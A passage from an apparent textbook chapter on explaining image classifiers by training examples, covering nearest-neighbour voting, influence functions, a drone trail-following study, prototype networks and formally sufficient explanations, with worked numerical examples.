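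| B | stop | (4, 3) | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| C | give way | (0, 5) | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| D | give way | (3, 0) | 0.40 | 4.0 |

With k = 3, cosine distance retrieves A, B and C, two of which are stop signs. Euclidean (straight-line) distance retrieves B, C and D, two of which are give-way signs. Cosine distance ignores the length of an embedding, so image A counts as a perfect match although both its numbers are twice as large. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) lists both measures and a third, the dot product, which would retrieve the same three images as cosine distance here. The choice of distance seems to matter less for real embeddings than in this toy example. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, note that earlier comparisons found similar results with cosine and Euclidean distance.

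The choice of layer can greatly affect which training images are retrieved as neighbours. Dong and colleagues trained a network with 20 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrieved neighbours for one blue car at different layers. Neighbours from the early layers had the same blue and white colours but little common structure. Those from the middle layers were cars with similar bonnets, headlights and tyres. Some from the deepest layers looked quite unlike the test image and shared only the general form of a vehicle. Each of these images is close to the test image in the network's representation at some layer, so a viewer can learn little from a set of neighbours without knowing which layer it came from.

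### Neighbours as illustration, neighbours as voters

A developer can leave the network's output unchanged and show the neighbours beside it. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) takes this approach because it suits almost any network and never reduces accuracy. Alternatively, the developer can remove the network's last layer and give the new image the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. This produces a *k-nearest-neighbour classifier*, in which the neighbours determine the label. *Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition* (2026) describes a current example that compares each new sample with a gallery of labelled embeddings by cosine distance and takes a majority vote.

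The two designs can give different labels for the same image. Suppose the last layer of the toy network gives "stop" a score equal to the first number in the embedding, and gives "give way" a constant score of 3.5. It then labels all four training images correctly. It labels the new photograph "give way", because the "stop" score is only 3, but the nearest neighbours by cosine distance favour "stop" by two votes to one. A developer who added neighbours afterwards would be explaining "give way" with two stop signs. If the program searched only among images of the predicted class, it would show C and D, which would hide the conflict.

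Dong and colleagues' example attribution for deep networks uses the voting design, with each of the k neighbours weighted 1/k. The weighted labels add up exactly to the vote's prediction, not to the original network's. On CIFAR-10, with embeddings from layer 16 or 19, the vote was about as accurate as the original network. With layer 15, accuracy dropped sharply and the neighbours included images from several other classes. The number of neighbours made much less difference. Developers therefore have to tune the choice of layer, and if they do this on the test images, they need fresh images to measure the final accuracy.

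Voting also lets the stored labels directly affect the decision. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) classified images by a vote among training images from a large photograph collection and traced some errors to wrong labels, such as those on sheep. Another problem was the class "canoe", for which the training set contained various kinds of boat and the validation set only kayaks. In a voting classifier, a person who inspects the neighbours can see the mislabelled image that helped to cause an error. If the neighbours are retrieved only after the decision, to explain it, a mislabelled one may have had no effect on the result.

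### Similar images and influential images

Another reason to show a training image is that the network would have behaved differently without it. The direct test is to remove the image, retrain the network and compare the outputs, but this means retraining once for every training image. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

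Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output for image z fits the label when the network has parameters θ. For a network trained on n images, removing training image z changes the loss on a test image t by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The term ∇L(z, θ) lists the derivatives of the loss on z with respect to every parameter and describes how z influences the parameters during training. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse converts the influence of z into a shift of the parameters, which is larger in directions where moving them raises the loss on the other training images only slightly. Multiplying by ∇L(t, θ) then gives the change in the test loss. If the result is positive, the prediction would have been worse without z, so z was helpful.

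A model with one parameter, θ, shows how rough the estimate can be. It learns the average of 2, 2, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − y)² for each number y. Training gives θ = 3, and H is 1. The derivative for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 shifts θ by −3/4, to 2.25, but retraining without the 6 gives 2. The formula underestimates the shift because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the weight of the 6 to its complete removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals in this way when a model has many parameters relative to the number of training samples, even if the model is simple.

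Koh and Liang showed that the training images that influence a classification need not resemble the image being classified. They trained two classifiers on 900 images each of dogs and fish, then examined a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. The first classifier was a support vector machine, an older type of model, which compared raw pixels. Fish close to the test image mostly helped its classification, and dogs mostly harmed it. The second was a large neural network in which they retrained only the last layer. Some of the most helpful training images for this network were dogs that it represented very differently from the test fish. Such images can help set the boundary between the classes, but a search for similar images would never retrieve them. In another model, which distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, many training images of sevens harmed the classification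 of another seven.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that methods often disagree because they answer different questions. Even the similarity of two embeddings is an exact influence score for one artificial kind of training step. In that step, the last layer changes slightly so as to raise the output for training image xᵢ, whatever its label. The output for the new image x then rises by

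η h(x) · h(xᵢ)

where η is the size of the step. This score leaves out the training image's label and how badly the network fits it, both of which affect real training. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, Li and colleagues used a model simple enough for exact calculation. Ranking the training images by the influence-function response gave almost no correlation with ranking them by the effect of a single training step. Better approximations cannot remove a disagreement of this kind.

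Singla and colleagues nevertheless found that visual similarity can predict influence rather well. For each of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, they ranked the training images of the same class by similarity, removed the most similar ones and retrained the classifier. For 55% of the test images, removing at most 1,280 training images was enough to make the classifier get the test image wrong. The figures were 28% and 31% for two attribution methods that needed more computation, with 20 and 10,000 trained models respectively. The similarity ranking used an embedding from a separate network trained without labels. The classifier's own embedding did worse, so the images it placed closest to a test image were not the best guide to what had influenced the classifier. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) states that visually similar training images are not guaranteed to be the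 influential ones in image generators either.

The formula for influence functions assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a convolutional network that met neither condition, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain that real networks usually violate both assumptions and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Even removing an example and retraining doesn't give a fixed result to compare against, because retraining depends on chance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues also tested three versions of the method on language models, and found that the high-scoring training examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the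 property in question. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents a version that avoids inverting H and is as accurate as the best classical versions.

With a voting classifier, it is possible to calculate exactly how deleting an image from the gallery would change the vote. If image A is deleted from the toy gallery, the three nearest images by cosine distance become B, C and D, and the vote flips to "give way". This calculation holds the embedding fixed. If A was also in the network's training data, deleting it from the gallery does not remove its effect on the embedding.

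### A drone on a forest trail

In *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Lee, Clarke and colleagues tested the voting design on a navigation task for drones at NASA's Ames Research Center. A drone following a forest trail has to tell from its camera whether it is pointing to the left of the trail, along it or to the right. If the classifier returns "left", the drone should turn right.

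The images came from a hiker who walked forest trails with three cameras on his head, facing forwards, left and right. Each camera took ten images a second, and each image was labelled by the camera that took it, so none needed labelling by hand. Lee and colleagues used the two recordings with the best image quality, a total of 25,868 images, and shrank each image to 101 by 101 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network with an embedding of 200 numbers, then replaced its last layer with a vote among the three nearest training images by cosine distance. If all three had different labels, the classifier used the nearest one's label.

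A random split of the images into training and test sets initially gave close to perfect accuracy. Inspecting the nearest training images showed that each test image had an almost identical neighbour, taken from an adjacent frame of the same recording. The test had therefore measured little more than whether the classifier could recognise frames it had practically seen already. A saliency map for a test image would not have exposed this, because it does not compare the image with the training set. Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* lists such leakage among the data problems that explanations from training samples can detect.

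Lee and colleagues then cut the recordings into chunks of 64 consecutive images and assigned whole chunks to training or testing. They kept only the middle 32 images of each test chunk, which left a gap of at least 16 images on either side. The new training set had 15,488 images and the new test set 5,184. On this test set the voting classifier was right 89.8% of the time and the original network 89.1%. The difference is about 35 images, and both classifiers' results varied a little between training runs, so voting did not reduce accuracy but did not clearly improve it either.

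The corrected split is still a fairly easy test. Sixteen images from one camera cover 1.6 seconds of walking, so the test images show the same walks as the training images, only a few steps further on. Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test, dividing the data into ten sections and testing each with a network trained on the other nine. Accuracy was much lower on the final section than on the rest, which suggests that the 89.8% figure would not hold on an unfamiliar trail.

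In most of the examples they show, the neighbours look much like the test image, with similar foliage, rocks and light. But they also picked out matches that a person would reject:

- The classifier matched paths with rock walls, apparently because of their colour and texture. The drone should fly towards a path and turn away from a wall.
- It matched the shadow of a tree on the ground with the silhouette of a tree against the sky.
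- It matched a test image with a mountain landscape, apparently because both were dark at the bottom and light at the top.
- In two other cases it ranked a neighbour above another that looked more similar to the test image.

Some of the problems came from the data. Many images show no clear path, so even a person could not say which label is right. In one image labelled "centre", trees block the middle of the view.

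### What the votes were worth

Lee and colleagues also counted how often the three neighbours agreed. Their counts give these error rates:

| Vote of the three neighbours | Test images | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,548 | 261 | 5.7% |
| Split | 636 | 270 | 42% |
| All test images | 5,184 | 531 | 10.2% |

When the two nearest neighbours had different labels, the classifier was wrong in 181 of 397 cases, or 46%. All three neighbours had different labels in only 18 cases, and the classifier was wrong in 14 of them.

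Lee and colleagues write that the majority of the errors came from unanimous votes, and conclude that agreement among the neighbours is not a reliable sign of a correct prediction. Their counts give 261 unanimous errors out of 531, which is 49%, just short of a majority. The conclusion also understates how informative the vote is, because a split vote was about seven times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. It does hold for anyone who wants to act on unanimity alone. An operator who accepted only unanimous votes would reject 366 correct decisions along with 270 wrong ones, and about one in 17 of the accepted decisions would still be wrong. These rates are also less certain than 5,184 test images would suggest, because the images come from 162 short runs of consecutive frames, and adjacent frames tend to be right or wrong together.

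Unanimous errors are a problem for explanation as well as for safety, because the viewer sees three training images that all support the wrong label. In the voting design, those images accurately explain why the classifier went wrong. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Guan and Gupta, 2018) builds a warning score on a related comparison, between a classifier's output and the input's neighbours.

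### Do the neighbours misdescribe the network?

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that explaining a classifier by similar cases is generally a bad idea, mainly because such explanations are unsound, meaning that they contain something untrue about the system. People who see three similar stop signs will assume that the network compared the photograph with stop signs, when it actually multiplied an embedding by weights. Dodge makes an exception for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the explanation is sound, but notes that few developers use them. They account for at most 3.3% of entries in a 2021 survey of machine-learning competitions.

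One symptom of unsoundness is an explanation that refutes itself, such as "I labelled this an A, and 10% of nearby things are As". In earlier work by Dodge and others on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, 16% of the test cases had this defect, because fewer than half of the people with identical recorded features had the outcome that the model predicted. The toy network had the same defect when it returned "give way" for an image whose neighbours were mostly stop signs.

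Lee and colleagues' design addresses the objection of unsoundness. The neighbours it displays are the ones whose votes determined the label, so the explanation cannot contradict the decision. At worst it looks weak, as in the 18 cases where a single neighbour determined the label. But the design changes the classifier, so the neighbours explain the hybrid's decisions and are sound evidence about the original network only where the two agree. Their similar error rates, 10.2% and 10.9%, don't establish how often that happens, because the two classifiers could still disagree on anything from 0.7% to about 21% of the images. An engineer who wants to rely on the neighbours therefore has to install the voting classifier in the drone and repeat on it any test already run on the original.

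There is also a partial defence for ordinary networks, which *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* sets out for text classifiers. Suppose training penalises large weights in the last layer and reaches the minimum for that layer. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training images, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The score for a new image x is then

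s(x) = α₁ h(x₁) · h(x) + α₂ h(x₂) · h(x) + … + αₙ h(xₙ) · h(x)

Each term is the similarity between the new image and one training image, multiplied by a factor αᵢ that depends on how strongly that training image still influences the score. In this sense, an ordinary network classifies by similarity to its training images, contrary to Dodge's objection. But the sum includes all n training images, and αᵢ is close to zero for any image that the network already classifies with great confidence. The nearest neighbour may therefore contribute almost nothing, while a more distant image that is hard to classify contributes a lot. Showing the three nearest images would still misdescribe the decision unless their terms dominated the sum.

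### What a learned distance leaves unexplained

The vote is easy to follow, but it is a very small part of the hybrid classifier, and almost everything that was opaque about the network remains opaque. Lee and colleagues' network had 131,843 parameters, and the vote replaced the 603 in its last layer. The other 131,240 still compute the embedding, which determines the distances between images and therefore which images are counted in the vote.

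The viewer cannot tell from the neighbours why two images are close. Lee and colleagues attribute the confusion of paths with rock walls to colour and texture, which is plausible, but they inferred this by looking at the pictures. Testing it would mean changing the colour of a path and seeing whether its neighbours changed. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends inspecting the neighbours of wrongly classified images for clues to a better set of features or a better distance. Inspection works best when the neighbours look wrong. With the white-line shortcut, they would look right, and the vote would be unanimous and sound.

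Several researchers have responded by explaining the neighbours' vote in terms of features. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that in high dimensions the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret, and looks for features that account for the vote. Gradient methods do not work directly on a vote, because it jumps from one label to another instead of changing smoothly. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) therefore rewrites the vote as a three-layer network that makes exactly the same decisions and allows each feature to be scored. In the drone's classifier, though, these features are the 200 numbers of the embedding. Tracing their scores back to the pixels would require the same methods as a saliency map and raise the same doubts about faithfulness.

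Kenny and colleagues link regions of the new image to regions of its neighbours. One of their two algorithms finds the region that matters most in the new image, then searches 50 neighbours for the region with the closest representation that also mattered to the network. In one example, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The highlighted regions were blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had learned to associate these with fences. To check that the highlighted regions in the training images mattered, they hid those regions and trained the network further. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 62% when they hid random regions. On ImageNet the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%, so the evidence there is much weaker. Networks that learn image parts during training use such comparisons to make the decision itself.

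Distances are also hard to interpret. Dodge observes that the same distance can be harmless far from the boundary between two classes but enough to change the label close to it, so a cosine distance of 0.04 has no fixed meaning. The ranking also depends on what the embedding leaves out. If the toy embedding lost its second number, image D would match the photograph exactly by Euclidean distance, and B would no longer be nearest. Lee and colleagues suspect an omission of this kind in the drone's network, which has no measure of depth to separate a path from a wall. They could suspect it because the match looked wrong, but a reader could not detect a missing feature from neighbours that look right.

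## Prototype networks and explanations that guarantee the decision

A *prototype network* compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and computes its class scores from those comparisons. The comparisons also serve as the explanation, whereas whole-image neighbours may have had no effect on the decision. But a viewer sees only a few of the comparisons, and those may not be enough to determine the label. Researchers have used formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a program, to find out how many comparisons are needed.

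### How ProtoPNet scores an image

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original design, ProtoPNet, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch of the photograph.
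2. The network holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype p is a list of numbers as long as z. The network computes the similarity of every prototype to every cell.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of these 2,000 numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The similarity in step 2 is

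sim(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ‖z − p‖ is the straight-line distance and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 4.6.

The training objective favours networks in which every image has a patch close to some prototype of its own class and patches stay far from the prototypes of other classes. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from a training image of the same class, so a developer can display the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Finally, training adjusts the weights in step 4, pushing those between a prototype and the other classes towards zero, because an argument such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B" is hard to follow.

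In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network matched the bird's head to a prototypical head of that species with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing to a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. The viewer sees both pairs with the matching region marked, so the explanation combines an analogy with something like a heatmap. When Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks, accuracy on cropped bird photographs changed by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points.

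Later designs mostly change how the network stores or combines its prototypes. ProtoPool lets several classes share a pool of prototypes. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree that checks for one part at a time, and PIP-Net can abstain when no prototype matches confidently. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) describes a network that learns separate prototypes for each channel of a climate or satellite image, so the explanation can distinguish a pattern in one physical variable from one in another.

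Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on these networks. Several of the problems they list concern the comparison itself:

- A similarity score does not show whether the colour, the shape or the texture matched. In one ProtoTree example, pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person scored between 0.960 and 0.993.
- The marked region may not be the one that determined the score. One benchmark tests for this by changing the background and measuring how much the prototype's score moves.
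- Two training runs can produce different prototypes, and so different explanations.
- A prototype can be a shortcut. A PIP-Net for skin lesions learned one that matched coloured patches found only in the images of benign lesions.

They found no paper that tackled the obstacles to using prototype networks safely in practice.

### A royal penguin's beak

Even if every comparison is sound, the ones on display may not settle the decision. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It divides the image into four patches and has five prototypes. The names of the prototypes are only there to help the reader, since training does not produce any. For one image, the similarities are:

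| Patch | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Highest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The weights for the two classes, emperor first, are

W = [[10, 10, 7, 0, 0], [0, 0, 5, 10, 15]]

and the class scores are

emperor: 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 + 0×8 + 0×2 = 47

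royal: 0×1 + 0×3 + 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

The label is "royal penguin". If the explanation shows only the best match, it tells the viewer that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Now take a second image whose highest similarities are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2:

emperor: 10×6 + 10×7 + 7×1 + 0×8 + 0×2 = 137

royal: 0×6 + 0×7 + 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

The network labels this one "emperor penguin", yet the best match is still the royal beak, with the same similarity of 8. The same explanation fits both images, so it does not entail the decision. The explanation is accurate but incomplete. The beak contributed 80 of the 115 points in the first image, but the label also depended on the emperor features being weak.

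### Conditions that entail the label

A *sufficient explanation* is a condition that the image meets and that guarantees the same classification for every input meeting it. Write c(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, v for the image to explain, and Ω for the set of inputs that the guarantee has to cover. A condition φ is a sufficient explanation of the label of v if φ(v) is true and

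for every x in Ω: φ(x) ⇒ c(x) = c(v)

The explanation "The best match is the royal beak, at 8" fails this test because the second penguin image also meets that condition but gets a different label.

In most of the literature, the condition fixes some features of the input at their values in v and lets the others vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as such a subset of input features, and takes Ω to be a small ball of inputs around v. Fixing every feature always guarantees the decision but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is *minimal* if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee, and *minimum* if no sufficient set has fewer features. In a three-feature example from *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), features 2 and 3 together form a minimal set, but feature 1 is sufficient alone and so is the minimum.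 Logicians call sufficient explanations of this kind *abductive explanations*.

### Fixing pixels

For an image classifier, the natural features to fix are the pixels. The basic algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one at a time. It frees a pixel, then uses a verifier to check whether any allowed change to the pixels freed so far could alter the label. If the verifier proves that none could, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again, and it becomes part of the explanation.

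*VeriX* (2022) gives the running time as the number of features times the time for one check. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 checks, and each check is an NP-hard problem, so the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers for large networks therefore run with a time limit. If a check runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the pixel fixed, which preserves the guarantee but makes the explanation larger than necessary.

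In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain how a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units classifies a handwritten digit when each free pixel can change by up to 0.25. The standard explanation covers so much of the image that they consider it too coarse to be meaningful. They propose splitting the pixels into three groups: those that the verifier proved harmless, those for which it found a change that alters the label, and those for which it was inconclusive. In their example, the second group is small and points to a readable change in the digit's shape.

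The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the pixels. A good order would start with the least important pixels, but the explanation is supposed to reveal which those are. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid the problem by freeing many pixels at once. They compute an upper bound on how far a whole group of free pixels could shift the scores towards a rival class, and free the group only if the bound leaves the label unchanged. Testing each pixel separately would not be enough, because two pixels that are irrelevant on their own can change the label together. The method produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a widely used deep architecture, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods are intractable. Because the bound can overestimate the shift, the sets may be larger than the true minimum.

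Soria and colleagues object that pixels are the wrong unit of explanation, however fast the computation becomes. People think about features such as beaks and crests, and a scatter of fixed pixels does not show which of these the network recognised. The guarantee is also narrow, covering only images that match the original exactly at the fixed pixels and differ from it by a limited amount elsewhere. It would almost certainly not cover a second photograph of the same stop sign taken from a metre closer.

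### Sufficient and necessary regions

Causal accounts explain a classification by testing whether the label changes when parts of the image are covered. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a region sufficient if the classifier still returns the original label when a fixed masking colour covers everything else. A region is necessary if covering it, with the rest of the image intact, changes the label. Both definitions require the region to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

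These definitions separate two networks that LIME and Shapley values could not tell apart. Network A recognised a stop sign from either its outline or its lettering, and network B needed both:

| | Network A: either is enough | Network B: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient regions | the outline; the lettering | the outline and lettering together |
| Necessary regions | the outline and lettering together | the outline; the lettering |

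The necessary regions show that only network B depends on clean lettering. A *complete* explanation, which is both sufficient and necessary, would be the outline and lettering together for both networks, so it again would not distinguish them.

"Sufficient" is a weaker claim here than in an abductive explanation, because it covers only one way of hiding the rest of the image. Revealing more of the image can change the label. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small region of it with everything else masked. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

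Kelly and Chockler prove that a region is an abductive explanation exactly when it remains sufficient for the label whatever values the other pixels take. They also prove that checking this condition is intractable, so their program approximates. It ranks the pixels by their estimated causal responsibility for the label, then uncovers them in that order until the label appears. It needs no access to the network's internals and takes about six seconds per image on ResNet-50. The program tries only some of the possible maskings, so the regions it returns are not guaranteed to be abductive explanations.

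Those regions are small, covering about 4% of the image on average, and the classifier can be much less confident when it sees only the region. It labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, and gave the sufficient region the same label with a confidence of 0.04, which was still the highest of all the classes. To recover the original confidence as well as the label, the program needed about 53% of the image on average.

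### Why one image has several sufficient explanations

Network A has two sufficient regions, and real photographs contain far more redundant evidence. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and searched for small sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. If a fifth of an image is enough for the decision, the rest often has room for another sufficient region.

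In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) counted the non-overlapping regions that were each sufficient for ResNet-50's classification in 3,923 ImageNet photographs. They found more than one such region in 92% of the photographs, but in only 48% when each region also had to keep 90% of the original confidence. The region counts are minimums because the search is approximate and stops at ten.

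An image can have a very large number of overlapping explanations. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green. If the whole image is green, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient explanation. There are six such explanations for four pixels, and about 63 trillion for 49 squares with a threshold of 24.

Which explanation a viewer sees can affect whether they notice a flaw in the classifier. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two sufficient regions overlapped with the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. Anyone who saw only one of the racket regions would have no reason to suspect that the classifier also labelled shorts as a racket.

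### Putting a guarantee on prototypes

Soria and colleagues combine the two lines of work. Their *abductive latent explanations* are sufficient explanations built from comparisons between image patches and prototypes, so the guarantee applies to parts a viewer can see.

The simplest version extends ProtoPNet's practice of listing the best matches. If the list is ranked by score, every unlisted prototype must score between zero and the lowest score on the list. For each rival class, an algorithm can then give every unlisted prototype the score in this range that most favours the rival. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient to guarantee the decision.

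For the first penguin image, a list with only the royal beak allows every other prototype a score between 0 and 8. The worst case gives 8 to the two emperor prototypes and to the black back, and 0 to the royal crest:

emperor: 10×8 + 10×8 + 7×8 = 216

royal: 5×8 + 10×8 + 15×0 = 120

"Emperor" wins, so the algorithm adds the next-best match, the emperor neck patch at 3. Now none of the remaining prototypes can score above 3:

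emperor: 10×3 + 10×3 + 7×3 = 81

royal: 5×3 + 10×8 + 15×0 = 95

Two prototypes guarantee the label, because "royal" scores highest even in the worst case. The second prototype is an emperor feature, included because its low score limits how strong the evidence for an emperor penguin can be. A viewer who saw it without this reasoning might well take it as a reason to say "royal".

A more economical version uses geometry. The prototypes stay where they are after training, so the distances between them are known. If a patch z lies at distance d(z, p) from prototype p, the triangle inequality limits its distance from any other prototype q:

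|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

Suppose an image patch is 0.1 from the royal beak prototype, which is 2 from the emperor neck patch prototype. The image patch is then between 1.9 and 2.1 from the neck patch prototype, so by ProtoPNet's formula their similarity is between about 0.20 and 0.24. Comparing the image patch with one prototype has therefore nearly determined its similarity to the other. This doesn't limit the similarity of other image patches, though, and ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity over the whole image, so the explanation also has to rule out a neck patch elsewhere.

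Soria and colleagues also tried a tighter bound. The distance from a patch to one prototype places the patch on a sphere around that prototype. The distance to a second prototype places it where two spheres meet. The algorithm encloses that intersection in a smaller sphere, which shrinks as comparisons are added. On several data sets with larger images, this took longer than the two days allowed.

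With either geometric bound, the algorithm adds comparisons until the predicted class wins even in the worst case, then tries to remove them one by one. It never calls an external verifier, and its running time grows with the square of the explanation's length instead of exponentially. The explanations are conservative because the bounds allow combinations of similarities that perhaps no real image could produce, and the explanation has to exclude those too.

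### How many comparisons it takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven data sets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives averages for five of these data sets. The middle columns show the number of single comparisons under the triangle inequality, and the last column shows the number of prototypes on an ordered list of best matches.

| Data set | Possible comparisons | Needed when right | Needed when wrong | Best matches needed, right / wrong |
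|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 37 / 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 277 | 394 | 868 / 941 |
| Pets | 18,130 | 749 | 18,130 | 68 / 123 |
| Cars | 96,040 | 992 | 31,634 | 12 / 141 |
| Birds | 98,000 | 671 | 98,000 | 217 / 352 |

The two counts are not directly comparable because each prototype on the ordered list represents a comparison with every patch in the image, or 49 comparisons for a bird photograph. Counted this way, the list for a correctly classified bird represents more than 10,000 comparisons, which the triangle inequality reduces to 671.

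For handwritten digits, an average of 6.2 comparisons guaranteed the label, and the sample contained no errors. For everything else, an explanation with the ten best matches was, on average, too short to guarantee the label. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading, but an average cannot quite show that. Correctly classified cars needed about 12 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. The conclusion is much safer for birds, where the average was 217.

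On every data set where the model made mistakes, wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. Explanations for misclassified birds and pets needed every possible comparison, so they didn't narrow down which similarities led to the label. Wrong predictions may need longer explanations because they often win by a small margin, which leaves little room for the similarities to vary without changing the label. The geometric counts come from only five random images per class, except on CIFAR-10, and inaccurate distance calculations in standard software made some bounds looser than they should have been.

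Nobody can read 671 pairs of image patches, let alone 98,000. Soria and colleagues accept this and present it as a finding about prototype networks, whose decisions rest on many more comparisons than their short explanations suggest. The explanation showing the woodpecker's head and wing is readable because it omits almost everything needed to guarantee the label.

### Minimal sufficient concepts

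A prototype network is a special architecture, but *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) extends the approach to more ordinary ones. It treats each number in the embedding as a *concept* and looks for a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the label. The class scores must be linear in the embedding, as they usually are, and each concept must have a known range, here from 0 to 1.

For a rival class, let Δ_q be the weight of concept q for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and let δ be the same difference between the two constants. If the explanation fixes the concepts in a set S at their actual values x_q, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

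Γ(S) = δ + Σ x_q Δ_q (over the concepts in S) + Σ min(0, Δ_q) (over the others)

The last sum gives every free concept the value that most raises the rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. The set S is sufficient if Γ(S) is positive for every rival class.

Suppose a classifier chooses "stop" over "give way" using three concepts, with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, differences Δ of 4, 1 and −2, and δ = 0. Fixing only the first concept gives 3.6 + 0 − 2 = 1.6, so it is sufficient alone. Fixing the second and third gives 0.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, which is also sufficient. This set needs both concepts, since the second alone gives −1.2 and the third alone gives −0.2. Both sufficient sets are therefore minimal, although they differ in size.

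The calculation needs only additions and comparisons. For a classifier of cats, dogs and birds with 512 concepts, a search took between 5 and 331 milliseconds, depending on the rule for choosing which concept to drop next. The slowest rule gave the smallest sets, but they still averaged 354 concepts, so guaranteeing a choice among three classes required about 69% of the embedding. Hoarau and colleagues suggest that many of the concepts duplicate each other because the task is so simple.

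The concepts are also hard to interpret, because a concept is by definition whatever makes one unit respond, which may not be anything a person would name. Hoarau and colleagues therefore trace the selected concepts back to the pixels with integrated gradients or a related method and show the viewer a heatmap. The label is guaranteed to hold while 354 numbers in the embedding keep their values, but keeping the heatmap's bright pixels fixed does not guarantee it.

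The proof also requires a known range, but many modern networks use units whose output has no upper limit. In those networks, a free concept could give a rival an unlimited advantage. Hoarau and colleagues built their classifier with units whose output stays between 0 and 1. For other networks, they suggest estimating the range from sample images, which would replace the proof with a statistical guarantee.

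### A guaranteed label can be wrong

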